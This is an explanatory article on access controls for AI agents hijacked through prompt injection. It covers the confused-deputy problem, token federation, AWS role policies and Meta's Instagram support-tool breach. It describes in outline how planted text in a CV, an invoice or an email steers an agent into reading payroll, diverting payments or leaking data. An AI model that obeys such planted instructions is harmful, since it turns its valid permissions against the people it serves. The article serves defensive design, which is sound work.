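# Access controls for AI agents that hold valid permissions but have been hijacked

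## How access decisions are made, and how an agent with valid permissions is misused

In computer security, access control determines who may use which data and services, and how. For decades, the "who" was either a person or a program that did what its code specified. Organisations now also grant access to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and makes calls to tools, files and services to carry out a task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created for agents in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions instead of only looking things up.

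A company's AI agent typically has its own identity, a set of permissions and a list of network addresses it may contact. It also reads emails, web pages and documents written by outsiders, and an attacker can take over its behaviour by putting text in one of them. The agent then acts for the attacker with the same identity, permissions and address list, so controls that check only those things continue to approve its requests.

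### The parts of an access decision

Suppose a company runs an accounts agent that may read the finance department's storage, send email and make payments of up to £10,000. When the agent tries to open a file, authentication establishes that the caller is the accounts agent, and authorisation establishes whether that agent may open the file. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) stress this distinction in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), because proof of identity does not establish whether a request should be allowed. They also allow for requesters that are software, and add that every operation a computer performs must be on behalf of a person or organisation with the authority for it. Most of the problems with agents concern this last requirement.

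The accounts agent is a principal, which Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define as the entity "to which authorizations are granted". A person or an organisation can also be a principal. A caller presents a credential, such as a digital key or a signed token, to show which principal it is or what it may do. Saltzer and Schroeder picture a wall around each protected object, with one door and a guard who compares something the guard knows with something the visitor possesses. The guard's position is now called the enforcement point, a component outside the language model that every call must pass through and that can refuse the call. Larger systems often split this job between one component that decides whether to allow the call and another that carries out the decision.

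Two principles from the 1975 paper still shape how engineers build these checks. The first is complete mediation, which means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority" and that designers should be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses an earlier approval. The second is least privilege, which means that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error.

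Both principles are hard to apply to agents. Complete mediation, as Saltzer and Schroeder noted, needs a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. When an agent submits a payment, the agent is the caller, but the idea of making that payment may have come from the employee who set the task or from a stranger's email. Surapani and colleagues observe that an agent needs permission to read an inbox, which is also a channel through which hostile text reaches it. Least privilege is difficult because the accounts agent's work next month depends on what arrives in the inbox, whereas an engineer can list in advance the files that an ordinary program will open. NIST had no settled answer in February 2026, when Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how to establish least privilege for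 an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

### Hardy's compiler

Programs with valid permissions were misused long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, and anyone who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output.

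Tymshare's staff wanted statistics on which language features customers used, so they had the compiler write to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. Ordinary customers could not write there, so the staff gave the compiler a permission called the "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the license, found it valid and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

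Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse output files outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to name files elsewhere. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there, and the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing only BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The output code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff later added the licence.

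Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler ran with two authorities, the customer's for writing the debugging output and Tymshare's for writing the statistics. When the compiler asked to open a file, it could not specify which authority to use; in Hardy's words, it "had no way of expressing these intents". Tymshare first added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two, and other kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that both identifies an object and proves the holder's right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name, and a customer with no right to BILL would have no capability for it to give.

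Security engineers now use "confused deputy" for any program that is led into using its real authority for someone who should not benefit. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the version for agents, in which injected text manipulates an agent into using its legitimate authority toward the attacker's goal, and comments that "the agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The paper lists this separately from token theft, in which an attacker copies a credential and presents it from somewhere else. Better authentication can expose a copied credential, but it does not help when the real agent presents its own.

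### Why a language model is harder to repair than a compiler

The usual way to confuse an agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text that the model will treat as an instruction in something the agent reads. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model complies.

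David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote the article in December 2025 to warn security professionals against a tempting comparison with SQL injection. Programs use SQL to query databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a fragment of SQL into an input such as a web form, and the database runs it as a command. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's text separately so that the database engine can never interpret the text as a command.

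That cure cannot be applied to a language model. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV are both just part of that text. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over anything in the data that looks like one, or mark which passages are data. David C thinks such measures are worth having, but they add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. The article therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler could be repaired, but in David C's view a language model cannot be, at least not completely, so designers should work to reduce the likelihood of misuse and the damage it causes. They should assume that an attacker may get direct use of any tool the model can call, and should rely on deterministic safeguards outside the model to limit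 what those tools do.

That is an expert's judgement, and a hedged one ("may never be totally mitigated"). *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) gives a formal argument for it. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, and the word "pay" gets the same numbers in an employee's request as in a stranger's invoice. The paper analyses how well any method could tell, from the model's internal numbers, whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how far two probability distributions differ, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.98, the best possible method still mislabels one item in a hundred, and an attacker can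 keep trying until one of their own items is mislabelled as trusted.

The proof is strongest at the input, where the overlap follows from the shared vocabulary. Deeper in the network, where the surrounding text has changed the numbers, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap rather than derive one. Under that assumption, their theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not predict how often attacks succeed. The theorem also does not apply to systems in which a policy engine outside the model decides which tool calls may run, which leaves open a defense based on access control.

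*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a scheme in which grants of authority are cryptographically signed, and emails, documents and tool outputs count only as data. A fake grant in an email fails the signature check. Suppose an agent's grant lets it disclose some information to Alice, and an attacker plants a document with an instruction to copy in Bob from finance as well. An enforcement point outside the agent refuses the message to Bob, provided that its rules cover the recipient and not just the act of sending. The paper's theorem is that data can influence which permitted effects occur but can never produce one outside the grant. This is strong protection for an agent with a narrow grant. But the accounts agent is permitted to make any payment up to £10,000, and the theorem doesn't rule out an attacker influencing which of those payments it makes.

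David C describes a stricter proposal from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This rule suits many tasks, but not paying invoices. A supplier has no right to make payments from a customer's bank account, so an agent that read the supplier's invoice could not then pay it.

### Same inputs, same decision

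An access decision is a function of its inputs. For the standard controls it has roughly this form:

decision = f(caller, action, resource, destination)

The caller is the principal that makes the request. The action is what it asks to do, such as read or pay. The resource is the thing it acts on, and the destination is the network service that receives the request. A function always gives the same output for the same inputs. So if an honest call and a misused call match in all four, any rule f that uses only these inputs permits both or refuses both, however elaborate or carefully written it is. A rule can separate the two calls only if it also takes an input that differs between them.

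Hardy's case fits this form. The compiler asked the operating system to write to a file in SYSX. The request would have been identical if someone entitled to write there had asked for debugging output in the same file, because it had no field to show whose authority backed the file name.

Adding randomness to access decisions does not help when an attack looks the same as a legitimate request. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) consider two situations that the decision-maker cannot tell apart, one in which the action is appropriate and one that an attacker has arranged. Any policy must allow the action with the same probability p in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − p. These probabilities always add up to one, so an organisation can reduce one error only by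 increasing the other. If 99 in 100 such requests for a file are legitimate, refusing them all stops a great deal of work to prevent one theft, so most organisations will permit them.

Whether such a pair exists in a given deployment depends on what the system can verify, for example by checking a signature, asking the user or looking up an outside record, so the theorem does not show that every deployment has one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect the ambiguity to become more common as agents gain autonomy, but their proof does not cover this.

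They also ran an experiment that shows how much can depend on a missing input. They built 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the two emails in each pair differing by a single clause. One version claimed that the recipient's email assistant already had authority to reply, and the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, were given only the emails. They scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A better detector might learn to spot the claim, because the wording differed. But it couldn't determine from the email alone whether the claim was true, because that depended on what the user had told the assistant.

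*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar position by listing what a fully informed decision would need. In its example, the text "delete file with ID '13" is an ordinary clean-up request in one setting and an attack in another. Telling them apart requires knowing which piece of text led the agent to act, where that text came from, what the user wanted and whether the action serves that goal. Much of this is not recorded, so someone has to infer it from the workings of a neural network, which can be harder than writing the rule that uses it.

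An existing scheme, set out by Hu and colleagues, bases access decisions on many attributes of the requester, the object and the circumstances, including the time of day, rather than on identity or role alone. Designs for agents add the values inside each call, the current task, the origin of instructions and data, a judgement about purpose, or the history of the session. Any added input must differ between a legitimate call and a misused one, and must come from a source the attacker cannot write to.

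### The accounts agent and four misuses

The accounts agent has permission only to read finance storage, send email and make payments of up to £10,000. Finance storage includes the payroll file, which the agent needs at month end. The agent's network allowlist, the list of outside destinations it may contact, contains the storage, email and payment services.

An employee called Dana asks the agent to pay this month's invoice from a supplier, Northwind. The invoice arrived by email, and the sum, £4,200, and the bank details are on it. Finance staff keep a separate supplier register, which holds Northwind's true account. Four things can go wrong:

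1. The payroll read: the agent opens the payroll file, which it does not need in order to pay Northwind.
2. The diverted payment: the agent pays £4,200 into an attacker's account, which the attacker has presented as Northwind's new bank details.
3. The payroll upload: the agent uploads the payroll data to the attacker's own account at the storage service that the allowlist permits.
4. The inflated payment: the agent pays the real Northwind £9,400, because someone inflated the invoice. The invoice contains no planted instruction at all.

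Each misuse has a legitimate counterpart. At month end, the agent reads the payroll file as part of its job, with the same caller, action, file and service as in the theft. A rule that allowed this read only at month end would block the theft for most of the month, but not when the legitimate read is due.

The diverted payment differs from the payment Dana wanted only in the recipient's account number, which is a value inside the call and not one of the four inputs. Reading the number is not enough to detect the diversion, because suppliers do change banks and a new number may be genuine. Comparing it with the invoice is unreliable because the attacker may have written the invoice. The number can instead be checked against the supplier register, as long as finance staff keep the register correct and the agent cannot change it just because an email says to.

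In the payroll upload, the agent contacts a storage service it uses for legitimate work, but the account it uploads to belongs to someone else.

The inflated payment is a difficult case because the payee is real, the account is right, the sum is under the limit, and Northwind might properly charge £9,400 in another month. Nobody has hijacked the agent in the strict sense, since it is doing what Dana asked, but with a false figure. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a similar example, an email in which the sender requests a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The email is dangerous only if that statement is false, and a defence that looks for instructions hidden in data would find none. A system that ignored all such statements would never issue a refund, even when the approval was real.

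Checks on the agent's identity, its role and its network destinations permit all four.

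## Identity federation: what a verified identity proves about an action

Before the accounts agent can open a file or make a payment, the service it calls has to identify it. Programs used to identify themselves with a stored key, a secret string that an engineer copied into a configuration file and that worked until somebody replaced it. Many organisations now prefer identity federation, in which one system accepts another's signed statement of who a caller is. Federation fixes several serious problems with stored keys, but a hijacked agent passes its checks as easily as one that hasn't been hijacked.

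### One login, step by step

Suppose the accounts agent runs on a cluster, a group of machines that the company manages as one, and the finance files are in storage at Amazon Web Services (AWS). An engineer has registered the cluster with AWS as a source of identities and has created a role for the agent, which is a named set of permissions. The agent logs in like this:

1. The cluster gives the agent a token, a short list of fields with the cluster's digital signature. Anyone who has the cluster's public key can confirm that the cluster issued the fields and that nobody has altered them.
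2. The agent sends the token to AWS's token service and names the role it wants to use. It needs no AWS key for this step, as AWS's *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* explains, because the service validates the caller from the token.
3. The token service checks the signature and the expiry time, then compares the other fields with a trust rule that the engineer attached to the role. A sample rule from AWS names the issuer and requires exact matches on the subject and the audience.
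4. If everything matches, the token service returns temporary credentials. They last one hour by default. The agent can ask for as little as 15 minutes, or for longer, up to a maximum that the engineer may set as high as 12 hours.
5. The agent signs its calls to the storage service with those credentials, and the storage service applies the role's permissions.

The engineer writes two policies for the role. According to AWS's *API Operations*, the trust policy specifies who can use the role and the permissions policy specifies what they can do with it. The login settles only who can use the role. The login's four main fields are below, with the kind of event that would change each one.

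| Field | Value for the accounts agent | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's cluster | Moving the agent to another platform |
| Subject | The accounts agent, in the finance group | An engineer deploying the agent under another name |
| Audience | AWS's token service | A request for a token to use somewhere else |
| Expiry | 10:00 today | The cluster issuing a newer token |

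At 9:40 the agent opens an email containing a planted instruction to read the payroll file. The email changes the text the language model is working from, but not the agent's platform or name. Every field the token service checks therefore keeps its value, and the service would make the same decision at 9:41 as at 9:39.

AWS lists the errors that can end the exchange of a token for credentials, and none of them depends on what the agent will do with those credentials. The token may be invalid or expired, or the identity provider may reject it or be unreachable. The remaining errors concern malformed or oversized policies and regions the customer has not activated.

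How much a login proves about the caller depends on how tightly the engineer wrote the trust rule. Microsoft's *Important considerations and restrictions for federated identity credentials* describes a strict version that compares the issuer and subject with registered values, accepts only one audience, and does not support wildcards (symbols that match any value). AWS lets an engineer put a wildcard in the subject so that every program in one part of a cluster can use the same role. A successful login then proves only that the caller is one of those programs. AWS also warns about rules that trust Cognito, its sign-in service, without checking the audience, because users from a group the engineer never meant to admit could then take on the role.

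### Stolen keys and copied tokens

An attacker who finds a stored key in a configuration file can use it from anywhere, often for months. Federation removes the stored key and gives no credentials to unregistered programs. Tokens can still leak, so Microsoft overstates the benefit when it claims that this "eliminates the risk of leaking secrets". Anthropic's *Use WIF with Microsoft Entra ID*, a guide to using Anthropic's models from Microsoft's cloud, warns that the longer the token lifetime a customer accepts, the longer someone with a leaked token can exchange it for access. ("WIF" is workload identity federation, which means federation between programs.) The identity tokens that Microsoft issues in this arrangement can last up to 24 hours.

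The access token that Anthropic returns is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. In the guide's example, it lasts 600 seconds. An attacker who copies the token from a log file to a laptop can use the agent's access from that laptop until the token expires.

Engineers can close this gap with sender-constrained tokens, which work only for the program that first received them. One internet standard for these tokens is Demonstrating Proof of Possession. The agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one secret, and the token service writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each request, the agent sends a fresh proof, signed with the private key, that includes the request's type, address and time. The receiving service refuses the token if the proof is missing or if a different key signed it. The attacker's laptop has the token but not the private key,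 so its requests fail.

None of this hinders an attacker who steers the agent instead of copying its token. The agent has the private key and signs a valid proof for whatever call it makes. The proof does not cover the request body, where a payee's account number would be, but covering it would not help, because the agent would sign the attacker's account number too. Short token lifetimes don't help much either. They limit a thief with a copied token to at most ten minutes, but Anthropic's software fetches a new token whenever the old one expires, so someone who has hijacked the agent keeps access for as long as the hijack lasts.

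### The agent's own identity, or its user's

In the login above, the agent acts under its own name. The storage log therefore shows clearly that the accounts agent opened a file, and an engineer can cut the agent off without locking out any employee. But the agent works for many people, so its permissions have to cover whatever any of them might properly ask for, and the storage service can't identify which of them is asking.

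The company could instead let the agent use Dana's identity, with a token that names only Dana. The services it calls would then apply Dana's permissions, so the agent could do anything Dana could, including things unrelated to invoices, but nothing more. If it opened the payroll file while Dana was at lunch, the log would show that Dana had opened it.

A third arrangement names both Dana and the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) defines a standard way for a program to trade one token for another. OAuth is the family of standards through which most applications obtain tokens. The standard supports impersonation, which is the borrowing just described, and delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity. For delegation, the agent hands over Dana's token and its own, and receives a token that lists Dana as the subject and the agent in a separate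 "act" (actor) field. Engineers often call this an on-behalf-of token. API Evangelist's guide to the standard, also titled *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describes a "may_act" field as well, which a token can use to record in advance who may act for its subject. A service that receives an on-behalf-of token can require that both Dana and the agent have the right to do what the agent is asking.

AWS has a related feature called source identity. A company can have its identity provider write a user's name into the signed token, and AWS then attaches the name to every call in the session, even if the program switches to another role. Nobody can change the name once it is set. An investigator can therefore trace a file access back to Dana's session, although a name in a log doesn't by itself limit the agent to Dana's permissions.

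### Two failures with one name

People use "confused deputy" for two failures that need different repairs. In one, the person asking has no right to something and the agent fetches it with its own permissions. Siu and colleagues reserve the term for this failure. They write R for the set of permitted pairs, so that (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access b. A confused deputy attack occurs when

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

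or in words, when the agent may access the target and the user it is working for may not. In their example, an employee with no access to the human resources database asks an agent to show everyone's salary, and the agent looks the salaries up because its own access is broader. At Dana's company, Sam from marketing might ask the accounts agent for the payroll file. Hardy's compiler fits the definition as well.

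Passing the user's identity along with an agent's request can stop the user from reaching files through the agent that they aren't allowed to open. Suppose Sam persuades an agent to request the payroll file, which Sam isn't allowed to open. The storage service receives a token that identifies both Sam and the agent, checks Sam's permissions, and refuses the request. Sam's persuasion doesn't affect the result because the language model has no part in the check.

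The other failure occurs when the user does have access. Suppose Dana both pays suppliers and prepares the payroll. Dana asks the agent to pay Northwind, and a planted line in the invoice email leads the agent to open the payroll file. The storage service allows this because the agent's token names Dana and the agent, who are both permitted to open the file. Every field in the token is accurate, since Dana did start the task and the agent is carrying it out. But the token has no field to show that the instruction to open the payroll file came from a stranger.

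Siu and colleagues treat this failure separately, as indirect prompt injection. By their definition, it occurs when the agent follows input from an unauthenticated source, such as an outsider's email, as an instruction, and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. Neither condition involves the user's permissions, so a service could know exactly what Dana may do and still be unable to tell whether an injection had taken place.

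Siu and colleagues' definition has a weakness that matters for payments. In one example, a cooking assistant ordering ingredients finds text on a recipe website telling it to use a particular payment card. They call this a violation, even though the user wanted the ingredients, because only the user should choose the card. But the formula that combines all their conditions allows an instruction from any source as long as the action serves the task, so the purchase counts as secure. The diverted payment raises the same difficulty, because paying £4,200 to settle Northwind's invoice looks like Dana's task unless you know that the account belongs to an attacker.

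Surapani and colleagues distinguish two kinds of record, which helps explain why identity is not enough. A delegation graph shows who holds authority and who passed it to whom, for instance from Dana to the agent. A provenance graph shows where each piece of content came from and where it may go. An email inbox belongs in both. They argue that a system should use both graphs to decide whether to allow a tool call. An on-behalf-of token carries part of the delegation graph and nothing from the provenance graph.

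How much an on-behalf-of token limits the accounts agent therefore depends on Dana's job. If Dana pays suppliers but has no access to payroll, the storage service refuses the payroll read, and the payroll upload fails too because the agent never gets the data. That protection is worthwhile, but the diverted and inflated payments still go through because paying Northwind is part of Dana's job. At month end, the payroll run starts on a timer, so there is no user's identity to pass along. The agent has to use its own permissions, and any planted text it reads during the run can lead it to misuse them.

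### How Meta's assistant gave away Instagram accounts

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking an AI support tool to have password reset links emailed to them. Meta, which owns Instagram, ran the tool, called High Touch Support, for people who had lost access to their accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system should have compared the email address in each request with the one on the account, but did not because of a bug in a separate piece of code. When a requester supplied a new address, the link went there. The recipient could then choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

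The requests were short and polite. Willison (2026) quotes one from a video, in which the attacker gives the target's username and a new email address, asks the bot to link the two and says thank you. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, describes screenshots in which the requester asks for a verification code to be sent to an address the account had never used. The attackers asked the assistant directly instead of hiding text in a document for it to find, and Willison thinks the case "hardly even qualifies" as prompt injection.

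The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) report that the breach affected 20,225 people, occurred on 17 April and was discovered 44 days later, on 31 May. Internal Meta documents seen by the New York Times put the number of affected accounts at roughly 34,000, of which attackers breached about 20,000 and changed the usernames of more than 3,500 (Isaac and Tan, 2026, *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*). Even the lower figure may be too high, because SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* points out that it may include people who used the tool to get back into their own accounts. Isaac and Tan include the Obama White House account, the best-known victim, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that Meta confirms the account was hacked and disputes that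 it was done through the AI tool.

Meta says that on the day it discovered the attacks, it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code and cancelled the reset links the code had produced. It also made the owners of affected accounts authenticate again to regain access. It promised to repair the email comparison before relaunching the tool, and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. Its wider plans for AI support changed little. In the internal documents Isaac and Tan quote, staff agreed "to leave all products on" and to pause one experiment, a chat for forgotten passwords.

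The attackers had no right to reset these passwords, but the support tool used its own permission to do it for them. Nothing in Meta's letter suggests that anyone impersonated the tool or stole its credentials, so stronger proof of the tool's identity would not have helped.

An on-behalf-of token would probably not have helped either. The definition from Siu and colleagues assumes a logged-in user, and High Touch Support existed for people who couldn't log in, so the system had no verified user whose permissions it could check. It needed to compare a value in the request with a record that the attacker could not alter, much as the accounts agent's payments need to be compared with the supplier register.

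Meta and its critics place the fault differently, but their explanations are compatible. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told the New York Times that back-end checks had failed and that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself". Willison blames the decision to connect a chatbot to a system that let it skip through the whole recovery process. A company can reasonably let a chatbot start a password reset if ordinary code reliably checks the address first, but Meta's code did not.

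### Standards for agents that act for people

Most current standards work on agent identity concerns agents that act for a named person, and it builds on the delegation token described above. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format for these tokens to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. McGuinness observes that the "act" field already exists, but that there is no consistent way to use it across the kinds of token a request may pass through and no agreed way to record what kind of entity the actor is. The proposal is an early one from an independent author, and its April 2026 version was due to expire on 1 November unless renewed.

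If services adopted such a format, they could refuse Sam's request for the payroll file even after it had passed through agents at two or three companies. This matters because each extra step is another chance to lose track of who asked. The format would not expose the planted instruction in Northwind's email, because Dana is correctly named at every step. It might limit the harm indirectly, since a payment service that could see an AI agent was acting for Dana might set a lower limit for the agent than for Dana in person, or ask Dana to confirm. An earlier copy of McGuinness's draft also lists Demonstrating Proof of Possession as a building block, but that addresses copied tokens, not either kind of confused deputy.

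NIST's February 2026 paper covers what agents are allowed to do as well as who they are, and its question about least privilege is relevant to planted instructions.

Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation, think the main unsolved problems lie outside identity, in enforcing controls at each tool call and in limiting the combined effect of calls that are each acceptable alone. They also want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated and open to challenge afterwards, but they found few documented deployments that reliably achieve all of this. On-behalf-of tokens mainly help with tracing. After a diverted payment, the company's auditors could use one to establish that the accounts agent sent the £4,200 during a task that Dana started, but they would need another record to discover that the account number came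 from an attacker's email.

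## Cloud role assignments: why a role permits more than the current task needs

After the accounts agent logs in, the cloud platform's policy engine checks each of the agent's calls to finance storage against written rules and allows or refuses it. The rules that matter most belong to the agent's role. An engineer writes them before the agent starts work and may leave them unchanged for months, so they have to cover everything the agent might be asked to do in that time.

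### How a policy engine reaches a decision

AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* sets out the order of events. AWS authenticates the caller, if the service requires it, and then gathers the facts of the request: the principal, the action, the resource and circumstances such as the time. It compares these facts with every policy that applies. AWS refuses all requests by default, except those from the account's root user, which has full access. A matching "allow" rule overturns that refusal, and a matching "deny" rule overrides any allow. In short:

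decision = allow, if at least one allow rule matches and no deny rule matches; otherwise deny

Here is a short policy for the accounts agent, assuming the company's email and payment services use the same kind of engine as its storage. The policy doesn't need to name the principal, because the engineer has attached it to the agent's role. The payment service enforces the £10,000 limit itself.

| Effect | Action | Resource | Condition |
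|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Read a file | Everything in finance storage | None |
| Allow | Send an email | The accounts mailbox | None |
| Allow | Make a payment | The company's bank account | None |
| Deny | Delete a file | Everything in finance storage | None |

Suppose the planted email leads the agent to request the payroll file while it is working on Northwind's invoice. The only deny rule concerns deletion, so it does not apply. The rule for reading files covers finance storage, where the payroll file is kept, so the engine allows the request.

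The policy also allows the diverted payment, because it permits this action (making a payment) on this resource (the company's bank account). The request contains the attacker's account number, but the policy doesn't check it. Rules can check such values, but they need more information than a role assignment normally uses.

A policy's conditions can't test directly for a hijack. AWS lists about 60 condition keys, which are facts that a policy can test across its services, covering the principal, the login session, the network, the resource and the request. None of them records which text led an agent to make a call. An engineer can use them to require a recent second-factor login or to refuse calls from outside the company's network. A key for the current time could confine payroll reads to the end of the month, but it compares the time with fixed dates, so somebody would have to update the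 policy every month. AWS also warns against using two of the keys to keep out unauthorised callers, because the caller supplies their values and can enter anything.

### Permissions that wait for other tasks

Suppose the accounts agent has only two jobs. To pay suppliers, it reads invoices, sends emails and makes payments. To prepare the payroll, it reads the payroll file and sends emails. Its role must cover both:

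role = needs(paying suppliers) ∪ needs(preparing payroll)

The symbol ∪ means everything that is in either set. While the agent is paying Northwind, some of those permissions are spare:

spare = role − needs(paying suppliers)

The agent's role lets it read the payroll file even when its current task doesn't require it. If the payroll run takes one hour a month, the agent needs this permission for one hour but holds it for about 720. An attacker who hijacks the agent can use the permission at any time during the rest of the month.

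The diverted payment uses the permission to make payments, which the agent needs for the task Dana has given it. Engineers can therefore stop the payroll read by removing spare permissions, but the diverted payment would still go through even if they removed all of them.

Engineers can't predict an agent's calls as they can an ordinary program's, so AWS advises customers that they "must assume an agent can do anything within its granted entitlements". It suggests that, besides asking what an agent needs to do, they also consider how much damage it could cause by acting outside its intended use. The advice covers mistakes as well as attacks, since an agent told to clear out temporary files might mistake live business data for temporary files and delete it.

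The company should assume that someone outside it will eventually read the payroll file through the accounts agent, and that the agent will make some payments of up to £10,000 each to the wrong people. It could accept the risk to the payroll file, or take the payroll work away from the agent and accept the extra labour.

AWS observes that developers often give an agent a role they already have, such as their own administrator role. That role may permit every storage operation because it was meant for a person who would use it with judgement. Developers also add permissions as an agent gains tools and rarely remove old ones, so AWS recommends a review every quarter.

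Product changes can also widen an agent's access. According to AWS, coding agents that use the AWS MCP Server have been able to switch between accounts and roles within one session since 5 June 2026. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers those tools and carries out the calls.) Developers previously had to stop the session, change their credentials and restart the server, so a hijacked session could use only one role through the server, whereas it can now try every role the developer has made available.

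### Narrower roles, permission boundaries and session policies

The simplest repair is to split the accounts agent into one that pays suppliers and one that prepares the payroll. If the planted email reaches the payments agent, that agent cannot read the payroll file because its role does not allow it. However, the company then has two roles to maintain, and an attacker who reaches the payroll agent can still get the payroll data. The split also does not prevent the diverted payment.

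A permission boundary is a policy that sets the most a role can ever allow. The company's security team attaches it to the role, and a permission takes effect only if it appears in both the role's policy and the boundary. AWS says an explicit denial in either one overrides the permission. Suppose a developer carelessly gives the accounts agent access to the customer database. If the boundary covers only finance storage, email and payments, the agent still cannot open the database. But the boundary has to include the payroll file, because the agent needs it at month end, so it does not stop a hijacked agent from reading it. AWS customers can also limit whole accounts with service control policies, which have the same problem.

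A session policy works on a shorter timescale. When a program asks for temporary credentials, it can attach a policy that narrows what those credentials allow. With all three in place:

effective permissions = role ∩ boundary ∩ session policy

The symbol ∩ means that only permissions present in every set apply, so a session policy can remove permissions but never add them. AWS recommends a separate session policy for each tool. For example, the accounts agent's invoice reader could receive credentials that give access only to the invoices folder. If a planted instruction led the agent to use the invoice reader to request the payroll file, the storage service would deny access.

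This is an improvement, but the limits depend on the tool, not the task. The agent also needs a tool that reads the payroll file, and the model chooses which tool to use. A hijacked agent can call the payroll reader while it is supposed to be paying Northwind, and that tool's credentials cover the file. To prevent this, the company would have to limit credentials to the task Dana started. It would also have to deny the model any general tool for running code, since code with access to the agent's underlying role could request new credentials without the session policy.

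A company can use session policies only if it controls the agent's code or the MCP server the agent uses. A company that buys a ready-made coding assistant can usually only choose the assistant's role in advance and put a boundary on that role. If the role is the developer's own, the boundary restricts the developer as well.

### Amazon's mark on agent traffic

A coding assistant often uses the same credentials as the developer who runs it, so a policy engine can't distinguish a file the developer deleted from one the assistant deleted. AWS has addressed this with two condition keys for calls that pass through the MCP servers it manages. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true for any such call, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the server's name.

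According to AWS, the agent sends a signed request to AWS's MCP server, which authenticates it, adds the two keys and forwards it to the target service, such as storage. That service decides whether to allow the request under the company's existing policies. Because AWS adds the keys itself, neither the agent nor an attacker can forge them. A company that runs its own MCP server can attach similar tags when the server requests credentials, but it must trust that nobody has tampered with the server's code.

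AWS's sample policy allows agents to read stored files but denies deletion when aws:ViaAWSMCPService is true. The accounts agent's company could write a similar rule for payroll:

```
Effect:     Deny
Action:     s3:GetObject (read a file)
Resource:   the payroll file
Condition:  aws:ViaAWSMCPService is true
```

Assume that the agent and Dana otherwise have permission to read the file. The rule would then produce these results:

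| Call | Is the mark present? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the file for the month-end payroll, through AWS's server | Yes | Refused |
| The hijacked agent reads the file, through AWS's server | Yes | Refused |
| The hijacked agent reads the file with a command-line tool | No | Allowed |
| Dana opens the file directly | No | Allowed |

The mark shows that an agent is acting, but its value is the same whether or not the agent has been hijacked. The rule therefore stops the theft only by also stopping the legitimate payroll run. With a similar mark on payments, the company could block the diverted payment only by blocking every payment the agent makes. The keys are most useful for actions that no agent should ever take, such as deleting the company's records, because refusing them all blocks no legitimate work.

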